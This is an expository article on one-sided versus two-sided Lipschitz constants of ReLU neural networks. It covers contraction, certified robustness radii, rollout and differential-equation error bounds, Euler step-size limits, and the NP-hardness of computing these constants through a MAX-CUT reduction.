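# Estimating the one-sided Lipschitz constant of neural networks: computational hardness and the looseness of two-sided bounds

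## What are the one-sided and two-sided Lipschitz constants of a neural network?

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. Researchers use this limit on a neural network's sensitivity, for instance, to prove that no small change to an image can flip a classifier's answer.

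The one-sided Lipschitz constant is defined for functions whose output has the same dimension as their input. Such a function f can describe a vector field, which assigns a velocity f(x) to every point x. A trajectory is a path that moves with the assigned velocity at each moment. Neural networks serve as vector fields in learned models of physical systems and in image generators that turn random noise into a picture by following a learned flow. The one-sided constant bounds the rate at which two trajectories can separate. If it is negative, all trajectories approach one another exponentially, a property that control theorists call contraction. The ordinary, or two-sided, Lipschitz constant is never negative, so it cannot indicate contraction.

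### The network and its Jacobian

A feedforward network alternates linear maps with a simple nonlinear function, the activation. The most common activation is ReLU, which replaces each negative coordinate by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). With one hidden layer the network is

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices and b₁ and b₂ are constant vectors. This is a two-layer network, because it has two linear maps. Each coordinate of W₁x + b₁ feeds one hidden unit, which is on if the coordinate is positive and off if it is negative. The record of which units are on at x is the activation pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, ReLU just multiplies by a diagonal matrix D(x) of ones and zeros, so f is affine and its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs, is

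J(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁.

The Jacobian of a deeper network is a longer product of the same kind, with a diagonal matrix between consecutive weight matrices. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and its Jacobian is constant on each region.

Some activation patterns are not produced by any input. For example, the identity function on the real line is a small ReLU network, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), whose two hidden units are never on together. If they were, the slope would be 2 instead of 1. A method that maximises over all patterns, including those that no input produces, therefore gets 2 for this network.

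### The two definitions

The two-sided constant L(f) is the smallest L for which

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L |x − y| for all x and y,

where |·| is the Euclidean length. The one-sided constant osL(f) is the smallest ν for which

(f(x) − f(y)) · (x − y) ≤ ν |x − y|² for all x and y.

The dot product picks out the part of the change in f along x − y. For two trajectories at x and y, this is the only part of their relative velocity that changes the distance between them.

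By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product lies between −L|x − y|² and L|x − y|² for every pair of points, so

−L(f) ≤ osL(f) ≤ L(f).

For a function on the real line, L is the largest absolute value of the slope, and osL is the largest signed slope. For example, −ReLU(x) has slopes 0 and −1, so L is 1 and osL is 0.

### From pairs of points to the Jacobian

Both definitions run over all pairs of inputs, which is awkward. The Jacobian turns them into a search over single inputs. Suppose first that f is smooth, and write v = x − y. Then

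f(x) − f(y) = ∫₀¹ J(y + tv) v dt.

The length of the right-hand side is at most |v| times the largest operator norm ‖J‖ on the segment (the operator norm is the most by which a matrix can stretch a vector). For the one-sided constant, take the dot product with v, which gives an average of v·Jv. Any square matrix splits into a symmetric part S = (J + Jᵀ)/2 and an antisymmetric part K = (J − Jᵀ)/2, and v·Kv is always zero. What remains is v·Sv, which is at most the largest eigenvalue of S times |v|². Neither bound has slack, as one can check by letting y approach x along the worst direction. So

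L(f) = sup ‖J(x)‖ and osL(f) = sup λmax((J(x) + J(x)ᵀ)/2),

with the supremum over all inputs x.

A ReLU network has no Jacobian at the kinks where a unit switches. The formulas still hold if they use only the points where the Jacobian exists, because Rademacher's theorem says a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of volume zero. A segment could run inside that set, along the border between two regions, but almost any small sideways shift moves it off the border, and the inequality for the original segment follows by continuity. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Scaman and Virmaux, 2018) states the formula for L in this form. *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (Centorrino, Gokhale et al., 2023) gives the counterpart for osL, which is that on an open convex set, osL(f) ≤ c if and only if the eigenvalue bound holds at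 almost every point.

Software can return the wrong slope for a network when the input to a ReLU is exactly zero. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, write the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). PyTorch, a standard deep learning library, sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so it returns a derivative of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that such failures occur only for a set of weights of measure zero, so a network with generic weights is safe.

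### Where the gap between them comes from

Take the linear field f(x) = Ax with

A = [[−1, 100], [−100, −1]].

Here AᵀA is 10001 times the identity, so L = √10001 ≈ 100.005. The off-diagonal entries cancel in the symmetric part, which is minus the identity, so osL = −1. Two solutions of x′ = Ax circle each other about sixteen times per unit of time while the distance between them shrinks like e^(−t). The two-sided constant alone shows only that this distance grows no faster than about e^(100t).

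Rotation and large negative eigenvalues are two sources of a gap between L and osL. In the eigenvalue case, the field pulls strongly inward, which makes L large and osL low.

| Matrix | L | osL | Source of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 | no gap |
| [[−1, 100], [−100, −1]] | 100.005 | −1 | rotation |
| [[−1, 0], [0, −100]] | 100 | −1 | a large negative eigenvalue |
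| [[−100, 0], [0, −100]] | 100 | −100 | large negative eigenvalues |
| [[0, 100], [0, 0]] | 100 | 50 | rotation, in part |

The gap between the two constants is modest for a matrix without structure. If the entries of a large n×n matrix are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, its operator norm is close to 2 and the largest eigenvalue of its symmetric part is close to √2. Very large gaps require structure, such as a damping term. If f(x) = −cx + g(x) with c > 0, then osL(f) = osL(g) − c, while L(f) can be as large as L(g) + c.

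### Signs and names

Optimisation researchers use the same inequality with the sign reversed and call it monotonicity. A field f is monotone if (f(x) − f(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y, which means osL(−f) ≤ 0. It is strongly monotone with parameter c > 0 if osL(−f) ≤ −c, so f is strongly monotone exactly when −f is contracting. *Non-Euclidean Monotone Operator Theory and Applications* (2023) notes this equivalence for general norms.

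If f is the gradient of a concave function, J is that function's matrix of second derivatives, which is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalue, so osL(f) ≤ 0. For example, the log-density of a Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction has gradient −x/σ² up to a constant shift, so osL = −1/σ² and L = 1/σ². The Jacobian of a smooth gradient field has no antisymmetric part, so L(f) is the larger of osL(f) and osL(−f). A network trained to approximate a gradient field need not be one itself, and its Jacobian can have an antisymmetric part.

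The word "contraction" also has two uses. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, use it in the classical sense of a map with L below 1, which brings points closer together. In the theory of differential equations, it describes the flow, and the vector field that generates the flow can have an L of any size.

### The logarithmic norm and the choice of norm

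For a linear map the one-sided constant has an older name. Germund Dahlquist and Sergei Lozinskii introduced the logarithmic norm independently in 1958, to bound the solutions of differential equations and the errors of numerical methods for them. For a square matrix A it is

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0.

With the Euclidean norm, ‖I + hA‖² is the largest eigenvalue of I + h(A + Aᵀ) + h²AᵀA. For small h this eigenvalue is 1 + 2hλmax(S) plus terms of order h², so μ(A) = λmax(S), which matches the Jacobian formula. μ is not a norm, despite its name, because it can be negative.

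The limit is defined for any norm, and its value depends on the norm. In the ℓ1 norm, which measures length by the sum of absolute values, μ(A) is the largest column sum, where each sum adds the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries. For the rotating matrix above, this gives −1 + 100 = 99, which is positive, so the matrix is not contracting in ℓ1 even though it is in the Euclidean norm. Conversely, Aminzare and Sontag (2018), in *Logarithmic Lipschitz norms and diffusion-induced instability*, study a biochemical system that is contracting in a weighted ℓ1 norm but not in the correspondingly weighted ℓp norm for any p > 1, including the weighted Euclidean norm.

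Changing only the weights in a norm can change the sign of the one-sided constant. The matrix [[−1, 10], [0, −1]] has a Euclidean one-sided constant of 4. Measuring the second coordinate in units a hundred times smaller reduces the off-diagonal entry from 10 to 0.1 and the constant to −0.95. Translating the resulting guarantee back into ordinary distance introduces a factor of up to 100. Centorrino and colleagues use a weighted norm to study a standard model of a recurrent network, x′ = −x + Φ(Wx + u), where W is symmetric and the activation Φ has slopes between 0 and 1. If the largest eigenvalue α of W is positive, they find a weighted Euclidean norm in which the one-sided constant is at most α − 1, so the network contracts whenever α < 1. This bound does not depend on the other eigenvalues of W, so one of them could be −1000, which can push the two-sided constant L above 1000, without affecting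 the conclusion.

L(f) and osL(f) without further marks are the plain Euclidean constants.

### Global and local constants

A global constant applies to the whole input space, while a local one applies only to pairs of points in a stated region, such as a small box around one image. The local constant is never larger than the global one. If the region lies inside a single linear piece of a ReLU network, the local one-sided and two-sided constants are those of a single matrix and are easy to compute.

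The Jacobian formulas also hold on a region if it is convex, because the segment between any two of its points then stays inside it. Jordan and Dimakis state their version for arbitrary open sets, but it can fail when the set is not convex. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) equals 0 for x < 0 and 1 for x > 1. Its derivative is zero everywhere on the union of the intervals (−1, 0) and (1, 2), but its Lipschitz constant there is 1. This error doesn't affect their algorithm in practice, because the algorithm works on polytopes, which are convex.

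For a vector field, a negative local osL guarantees that two trajectories get closer only while both remain in the region, so a proof of contraction also needs a region that trajectories cannot leave.

### What a reported number can mean

A published "Lipschitz constant" of a network may be one of several different quantities, and occasionally it is the exact value. Jordan and Dimakis compute exact local two-sided constants in the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms by solving a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. This takes exponential time in the worst case.

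More often it is a lower bound from samples: evaluate the Jacobian at many inputs and keep the largest result. This is cheap, but it limits the true constant from below only, and *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) pairs it with an upper bound for that reason. A small example shows how badly sampling can go wrong. The network

f(x) = −x + 20 ReLU(x − 1) − 20 ReLU(x − 1.001)

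has slope −1 everywhere except on an interval of length 0.001, where its slope is 19. (The term −x is itself a difference of two ReLUs.) A thousand uniform samples from [0, 10] miss that interval about nine times in ten, and then they suggest L = 1 and osL = −1, when both constants are 19. One sampled positive value disproves contraction in the plain Euclidean norm, but no number of negative ones can prove it.

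A heuristic estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound. Scaman and Virmaux derive an upper bound on L that requires finding the worst activation pattern for each layer, and for wide layers they search for it by gradient ascent. The search can miss the maximum, in which case the result may not be an upper bound. They report an error of at most 1% in the cases where they could also compute the optimum, which is good evidence but not proof.

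A guarantee requires a certificate, which is an upper bound proven to hold for every input in the stated region. The simplest certificate is the product bound. The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its functions, and ReLU has constant 1, so L(f) ≤ ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ for a two-layer network. Because osL never exceeds L, this also certifies an upper bound on the one-sided constant, but a product of norms cannot prove contraction, which requires a negative bound. For example, the field −x can be built as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), where both weight matrices have norm √2, so the product bound is 2 although the true osL is −1. Sharper certificates exist, and *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) presents a method that can certify properties including one-sided bounds over a region.

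### What NP-hard means

Exact values are rare because both constants are hard to compute in the worst case. "Hard" here is a term from complexity theory, which sorts yes-or-no questions by how the time to answer them grows with the size of the input. P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. NP contains those where a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if finding the proof is slow. For example, a completed Sudoku is easy to check, though filling one in can be hard. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. The class coNP contains the questions where a no answer has a short, quickly checked proof, and coNP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in coNP.

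A single input x with ‖J(x)‖ > 5 proves that L(f) is greater than 5, so deciding whether L(f) exceeds 5 is an NP-type question. Its complement, whether L(f) is at most 5, is a coNP-type question, and no single input can prove that the answer is yes. The same is true for osL, and anyone who wants a guarantee always has to answer the coNP-type question. Scaman and Virmaux ask the "at most" question and call it NP-hard, which is common usage because an algorithm for either question also answers the other when yes and no are swapped.

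Hardness rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, which almost all computer scientists believe, though nobody has published a proof. In late November, after AI systems had proved the algebraic analogue VP ≠ VNP, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now feels a proof "is not far". Even if P ≠ NP, hardness concerns the worst case over all networks, and a particular network may be easy. A computer can check all of the roughly one million conceivable activation patterns of a network with 20 hidden units, but a network with 100 has about 10³⁰, which is too many to check.

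## How do the two constants enter a guarantee?

A loose bound weakens some guarantees more than others. The certified radius of a classifier is inversely proportional to L. The error bound for a model that runs step by step contains powers of L, and the error bound for a differential equation contains an exponential of osL or L.

### The certified radius of a classifier

A classifier with K classes turns an input x into K scores f₁(x), …, f_K(x) and picks the class with the highest score, say class t. The margin M is the gap between f_t(x) and the second-highest score. An attacker tries to make some other class i score higher than t by adding a small vector δ to x.

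The difference f_t − f_i is the dot product of f with a vector that has 1 in position t, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the difference changes by at most √2|f(x + δ) − f(x)|, which is at most √2·L|δ|. It starts at M or more, so no class can catch up as long as |δ| is below

r = M / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) prove this formula in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. No factor smaller than √2 works in general. For example, if two classes have scores Lx/√2 and −Lx/√2 on the real line, the two-sided constant is L and the margin at x > 0 is √2·Lx. The formula then gives r = x, which is exactly the distance to the point where the predicted class changes.

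The radius depends only on the ratio of M to L. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both M and L by 10 and doesn't change the radius, so a small L alone is not evidence of robustness.

Replacing L with an upper bound on L gives a radius that is still valid but smaller. With a margin of 3 and L = 2, the radius is about 1.06. If the best available bound is 6, the radius falls to a third of that, about 0.35. This reduction is mild compared with the ones below, but it can still make a certificate worthless. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that earlier global bounds gave radii far smaller than the rounding of pixel values, even for small networks. Their own bound was tighter, but for a normally trained network it was still about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant.

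A local constant is enough if its region contains every perturbed input being certified. If L_R is the two-sided constant on the ball of radius R around x, the certified radius is the smaller of R and M/(√2·L_R). One can also treat the last linear layer separately. If L_sub is the constant of everything before the last layer, and w_i is the row of that layer's weight matrix for class i, then f_t − f_i changes by at most L_sub|w_t − w_i||δ|. The distance |w_t − w_i| is never more than √2 times the norm of the whole matrix.

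The one-sided constant cannot replace L here, because it requires equal input and output dimensions, and a classifier rarely has as many scores as inputs. Even when the dimensions are equal, the one-sided constant does not bound how much the scores can change. For example, if f rotates the plane by 90 degrees and stretches it by a factor of 100, then osL(f) = 0, but a perturbation of length 0.01 can change the difference between the two scores by √2.

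### Errors in a step-by-step model

Many reinforcement learning programs, which learn to act by trial and error, use a learned model to predict the next state of a robot or game from the current one. To predict H steps ahead, the program applies the model H times, using each prediction as the next input. This chain of predictions is called a rollout.

Let T be the true one-step map and F the learned one, with |F(x) − T(x)| ≤ ε for every state x. Start both from the same state, let x_k and x̂_k be the true and predicted states after k steps, and let e_k be the distance between them. Adding and subtracting F(x_k) gives

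e_(k+1) ≤ |F(x̂_k) − F(x_k)| + |F(x_k) − T(x_k)| ≤ L·e_k + ε,

where L is the two-sided constant of F. Since e₀ = 0, this unrolls to

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

The model makes an error of up to ε at every step, and each later step can multiply that error by up to L. With ε = 0.01 and H = 50 steps, the bound on the rollout error is 0.1 for L = 0.9, 0.5 for L = 1 and about 12 for L = 1.1. If the true constant is 1.1 but the only available upper bound on it is 3.3, the rollout bound rises from about 12 to about 4×10²³, whereas the same threefold overestimate reduced the classifier's radius by two-thirds.

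Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version that also covers random transitions, with error measured by the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions. They show that L can be the smaller of the model's constant and the true system's constant, because one can add and subtract T(x̂_k) instead of F(x_k). Using the model's constant requires a small error at states the real system visits, which held-out data can check, while using the true system's constant requires a small error at states the model predicts, where there may be no data. The bound is exact for some linear systems. For example, if T(x) = Lx and F(x) = Lx + ε on the real line, the error after H steps equals the sum.

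If a policy chooses each action from the predicted state, an error in the state also changes the action. L then has to be the constant of the whole map from one state to the next, including the policy's choice of action.

Programs often use rollouts to estimate total future reward, and they discount a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, with γ slightly below 1. If K_R is the Lipschitz constant of the reward function, summing the rollout bounds limits the error in this total to

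γ·K_R·ε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)).

Asadi and colleagues state this for L below 1/2, but the sum converges whenever γL < 1. For γ = 0.99 and L = 1, the bound is 9,900·K_R·ε. For L = 1.02, the sum diverges and gives no bound, so overestimating L by 2% can remove the guarantee.

One response is to avoid feeding the model its own output. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization*, cite the rollout bound as one reason to predict a chunk of H future states at once from the current state and H planned actions. This removes the powers of L from the bound, but the model has to learn H-step prediction directly, with no guarantee that its error on that harder task is small. Their method had the best average performance among those they compared on simulated humanoid tasks. This result is only weak evidence about the bound, because predicting in chunks also removes the long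 products of Jacobians that make training unstable.

### Differential equations

The one-sided constant becomes useful when the state moves continuously. Let x(t) and y(t) be two solutions of x′ = f(x). By the chain rule,

d/dt |x − y|² = 2(x − y)·(f(x) − f(y)) ≤ 2·osL(f)·|x − y|².

Multiply |x − y|² by exp(−2·osL·t). The product has a derivative of zero or less, so it never exceeds its starting value. Taking square roots gives

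|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ exp(osL·t)·|x(0) − y(0)|.

The more familiar bound uses L, and it comes from an inequality that Thomas Grönwall proved in 1919. One writes x(t) − y(t) as the initial difference plus the integral of f(x) − f(y), and then applies the triangle inequality:

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ |x(0) − y(0)| + L∫₀ᵗ |x(s) − y(s)| ds.

Grönwall's inequality turns the two-sided bound into a growth factor of exp(Lt). The triangle inequality loses information because it treats every relative velocity as if it pointed straight outwards. As *Existence of globally attracting solutions for one-dimensional viscous Burgers equation* (2014) points out, the resulting factor can never be less than one, even when all solutions attract each other. For f(x) = −x, the one-sided bound gives the correct factor e^(−t), while the two-sided bound gives e^t.

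For the rotating matrix A = [[−1, 100], [−100, −1]] from the first section, the two factors at t = 1 are

exp(−1) ≈ 0.37 and exp(100.005) ≈ 2.7×10⁴³.

The smaller one is exact.

The derivation also gives a two-sided constant for the flow map, which sends each starting point to its position at time t. That constant is at most exp(osL·t). *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) uses this bound to study classifiers whose layers approximate a flow. If such a classifier computes its scores from the end point of the flow using a final map with constant L_out, its certified radius is at least M/(√2·L_out·exp(osL·t)). The one-sided constant can therefore contribute to a classifier's certificate through the inner layers, where the input and output dimensions do match.

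### Adding model error

Now let the true system be x′ = g(x) and let the network f approximate g with an error of at most ε. The learned trajectory follows y′ = f(y) from the same starting point. With Δ = y − x,

Δ·Δ′ = Δ·(f(y) − f(x)) + Δ·(f(x) − g(x)) ≤ osL(f)·|Δ|² + ε|Δ|.

The left-hand side is |Δ| times the derivative of |Δ|, so dividing by |Δ| leaves |Δ|′ ≤ osL(f)·|Δ| + ε. (The division fails at |Δ| = 0, but one can work with √(|Δ|² + η²) instead and let η go to zero.) Multiplying by exp(−osL·t) and integrating, as before, gives

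|Δ(t)| ≤ ε(exp(osL·t) − 1)/osL.

When osL = 0, the bound is εt. When osL is negative, the error stays within ε/|osL| however long the simulation runs, because the field keeps pulling the two trajectories together, which balances the new error.

In *Modeling collective behaviors*, Zhang, Ringh and colleagues (2018) derive all three cases for a linear model of how averages over a crowd of agents change. They point out a trade-off between accuracy and stability, because a model that fits the velocities more closely may have a larger one-sided constant and a worse long-term bound.

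The sign of osL matters most over long times. With ε = 0.01 and t = 100, the bound is 0.01 for osL = −1, 1 for osL = 0 and about 2,200 for osL = 0.1. Replacing osL by an overestimate osL + a multiplies the growth factor for two trajectories by exp(at), which eventually becomes large even if a is small. Guarantees for diffusion and flow models, which bound Wasserstein distances between distributions of images, contain similar exponentials.

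Replacing osL with L gives the two-sided version. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (Janvier and Meunier, 2026) derives it for learned differential equations and uses it to explain why networks that closely match the true velocities can still diverge in long simulations. That explanation is incomplete, because a large upper bound allows divergence but doesn't cause it. If the learned field is Ax and ε = 0.01, the two-sided bound at t = 1 is about 2.7×10³⁹, while the one-sided bound is 0.0063 and stays below 0.01 for all t.

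Janvier and Meunier are right, though, that forcing a model to contract is a bad idea when the true system is chaotic. Nearby trajectories of a chaotic system separate exponentially, so its one-sided constant is positive, and an accurate model has to reproduce that separation.

A positive one-sided constant can make even the better bound useless. Cangelosi and Heinkenschloss (2024), in *Sensitivity of ODE Solutions and Quantities of Interest*, prove a refined version that replaces the global constant by one that varies along the computed trajectory. They tried it on a simulated hypersonic vehicle that starts at an altitude of 80 km and a speed of 5 km/s, with slightly wrong lift and drag coefficients. The bound passed 10¹⁰ within the first few seconds, because the one-sided constant was positive over a long stretch of the flight. (They approximated it by the logarithmic norm of the Jacobian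 along the trajectory.)

This result might depend on the norm. Cangelosi and Heinkenschloss used the unweighted Euclidean norm for a state that mixes kilometres, kilometres per second and degrees, and a weighted norm could give a smaller constant. But *A Contraction Theory Approach to Optimization Algorithms from Acceleration Flows* (2021) describes finding suitable weights as the most challenging part of proving that a system contracts.

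### Inputs and couplings

Guarantees for systems with inputs use both constants. Suppose x′ = f(x, θ), where θ is an outside signal, and f contracts in x at rate c > 0, meaning that its one-sided constant in x is at most −c. Let ℓ be the two-sided constant of f with respect to θ. Davydov and Bullo (2024), in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning*, give the bound

|x(t) − y(t)| ≤ e^(−ct)|x(0) − y(0)| + (ℓ/c)(1 − e^(−ct))·D,

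where D is the largest difference between the two input signals up to time t. The dependence on θ needs a two-sided constant for the same reason as a classifier does, since θ and x can have different dimensions. A loose ℓ is fairly harmless here, as it enters only linearly.

Loose bounds matter more for the couplings between subsystems. Suppose two subsystems contract at rates c₁ and c₂ on their own, and let ℓ₁₂ and ℓ₂₁ be the two-sided Lipschitz constants of each subsystem's velocity with respect to the other's state. A general test that Davydov and Bullo describe then reduces to ℓ₁₂ℓ₂₁ < c₁c₂. If both rates are 1 and both coupling constants are 0.5, the combined system passes, since 0.25 < 1. If the available bounds on those constants are 1.5, the same system fails the test, since 2.25 > 1.

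The matrix A fails the test even with exact constants. Its two coordinates each decay at rate 1, but the couplings both have size 100, and 100·100 is far greater than 1. The test uses only the sizes of the couplings, so it doesn't account for their opposite signs, which make them cancel.

### Time steps bring L back

A computer usually solves a differential equation in small steps. The simplest method, explicit Euler, replaces x by x + h·f(x), where h is the step size. Let Δ = x − y be the difference between two states before the step. The squared distance after it is

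|Δ + h(f(x) − f(y))|² = |Δ|² + 2hΔ·(f(x) − f(y)) + h²|f(x) − f(y)|².

The one-sided constant limits the middle term and the two-sided constant limits the last one. So a single step multiplies the distance by at most

√(1 + 2h·osL + h²L²).

If osL = −c with c > 0, this is below 1 exactly when h < 2c/L². For the matrix A, c = 1 and L² = 10001, so h must be below about 0.0002. The formula is exact for A, because A stretches every vector equally and its symmetric part is minus the identity:

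| Step size h | Steps per unit of time | Factor on the distance after one unit of time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 0.39 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.61 |
| 0.0002 | 5,000 | 1.0001 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 54 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 7×10¹⁴ |

The true factor is 0.37. With a thousand steps per unit of time, the computed solutions move apart although the true ones converge.

Here a loose L increases computing time. A bound three times too large cuts the permitted step to a ninth, so the program needs nine times as many steps. *From Contraction Theory to Fixed Point Algorithms on Riemannian and Non-Euclidean Spaces* (2021) expresses the speed of convergence in terms of the ratio κ = L/c, which it calls the operator condition number. The expression under the square root is smallest when the step is c/L², which gives a factor of √(1 − 1/κ²) per step. For A, κ is about 100 and the best factor is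 about 0.99995.

If L is finite, every contracting field has a step size for which explicit Euler contracts. Davydov and Bullo note that the converse also holds, for any norm. In the Euclidean case, suppose the map x + h·f(x) has a two-sided constant ρ < 1, and let Δ = x − y. Then Δ·(Δ + h(f(x) − f(y))) ≤ ρ|Δ|². Subtracting |Δ|² and dividing by h gives osL(f) ≤ (ρ − 1)/h, which is negative.

The condition h < 2c/L² can be far too strict when the field has no rotation. The diagonal matrix with entries −1 and −100 has osL = −1 and L = 100, almost the same constants as A, so the general condition again requires h < 0.0002. But one Euler step multiplies the coordinates by 1 − h and 1 − 100h, which are both below 1 in absolute value for every positive h < 0.02, a limit a hundred times larger. Meunier and colleagues use the corresponding rule for fields −∇φ with φ convex, where distances never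 grow if h ≤ 2/L. For a pure rotation, explicit Euler increases distances at every step size, so they handle that part of the field with a midpoint rule, which preserves distances exactly.

Implicit Euler avoids L in the guarantee. It chooses the new state z to satisfy z = x + h·f(z). Let Δ₀ and Δ₁ be the differences between two solutions before and after the step. Taking the dot product of Δ₁ with the difference of the two equations gives

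|Δ₁| ≤ |Δ₀|/(1 − h·osL), provided h·osL < 1.

For A with h = 0.1, ten implicit steps reduce the distance to at most 0.39 of its starting value, while explicit Euler would need 100,000 steps for a similar result. However, each implicit step requires solving an equation, and Meunier and colleagues found the training time prohibitive when they tried such steps in a classifier. The solver can also make the step size depend on L again. The simplest solver repeatedly replaces z by x + h·f(z), and the two-sided constant guarantees convergence only if hL < 1, which for A means h below 0.01.

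## Why is the two-sided constant NP-hard to compute?

The activation pattern of a ReLU network fixes its Jacobian, so L is the largest of finitely many matrix norms, each of which is easy to compute. But the number of patterns can grow exponentially with the number of hidden units, and no known method quickly finds the pattern with the largest norm in every network.

The simplest case is a two-layer network with n hidden units and one output. Let w_i be the vector of weights into hidden unit i, let u_i be the unit's output weight, and let σ_i be 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The Jacobian then has a single row, the gradient, and

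L(f) = max |σ₁u₁w₁ + … + σₙuₙwₙ|,

where the maximum runs over the reachable patterns σ, meaning those that some input produces. Each unit that is on contributes a fixed vector, so finding L means choosing the units whose vectors add up to the longest sum.

### A network with three hidden units

Take output weights (1, 1, 1) and hidden weights (1, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1), with no biases:

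f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂).

The three weight vectors are linearly independent, so some input produces each of the eight patterns.

| Units on | Gradient | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 1, 0) | √2 |
| 3 | (0, −1, 1) | √2 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, −1, 1) | √3 |
| 2 and 3 | (−1, 0, 1) | √2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

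So L = √3 ≈ 1.73, reached when units 1 and 3 are on. Turning on unit 2 as well reduces the length to 1, because its vector partly cancels the other two. The product bound is about 3.12, which is 80% too high.

A search that improves a pattern by switching one unit at a time can stop below the maximum. Suppose it starts with only unit 2 on, where the length is √2. Switching any single unit gives a length of 0, 1 or √2, none of which is an improvement, so the search stops there.

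### Cutting a graph in two

The squared length of the gradient in this example is

(σ₁ − σ₂)² + (σ₂ − σ₃)² + σ₃².

The terms correspond to the three edges of a graph with four points in a row, where the first three points stand for the hidden units and the fourth is always off. Each term is 1 if the two ends of its edge differ and 0 if they agree. Computing L² therefore means splitting the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. This problem, called MAX-CUT, is easy for points in a row, because alternating on and off makes the ends of every edge differ, but it is NP-hard for general graphs.

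The same construction works for any connected graph. The network has one input per edge and one hidden unit per point, and all output weights are 1. An edge from point i to point j has weight +1 into unit i and −1 into unit j, so its entry in the gradient is σ_i − σ_j. The squared length of the gradient is the number of edges cut. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, 2026) uses a version with several outputs and shows that every on/off pattern of the hidden units is reachable, except possibly all on and all off, which cut no edges. So L² is the size of the maximum cut, and a polynomial-time algorithm for L would also solve MAX-CUT. For a triangle, any split cuts at most two of the three edges, so L = √2.

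Scaman and Virmaux gave the first proof that L is NP-hard to compute. They started from a more general problem, which is to maximise σᵀHσ, where H is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues and each σ_i can be any number between 0 and 1. This is the same as minimising the concave function −σᵀHσ on a hypercube, which is NP-hard.

To turn this into a network, we write H = MMᵀ, use the rows of M as hidden weights, and set all output weights to 1. The entries of H are then the dot products w_i·w_j, and the squared length of the gradient is σᵀHσ. H has full rank, so the rows of M are linearly independent and every pattern σ is reachable. These patterns are the corners of the hypercube, and a convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner, so the maximum of σᵀHσ over the whole cube, including fractional σ_i, is L².

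The three-unit network is an instance of this, with

H = [[1, −1, 0], [−1, 2, −1], [0, −1, 2]].

The negative entries are the penalties for turning on neighbouring units together. The product bound replaces the corners of the cube with a whole sphere of radius √3. The largest eigenvalue of H is about 3.25, so the maximum over the sphere is about 9.74, whose square root is 3.12.

### Approximating L for two layers

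An exact value may be hard to compute even when a good approximation is easy. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, study the maximum over all patterns, reachable or not, of a two-layer network with one output. They bound it from above in polynomial time using semidefinite programming, which optimises over matrices without negative eigenvalues. In the Euclidean norm, their bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the true maximum. In the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the input by its largest entry, the factor is below 1.783.

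The factor of 1.25 is the best possible for a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that doing better is NP-hard for the problem of choosing signs to make the vector ±a₁ ± … ± aₙ as long as possible. The same hardness applies to L because the Lipschitz constant of the network |a₁·x| + … + |aₙ·x|, which uses two ReLUs for each absolute value, is this maximum length.

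If all output weights are positive, including unreachable patterns doesn't change the maximum. This is because the possible sums of the vectors u_iw_i all lie in a polytope whose corners are gradients that occur, and the longest vector in a polytope is always at a corner. With output weights of both signs, the maximum over all patterns can exceed the Lipschitz constant, as it did for the identity function.

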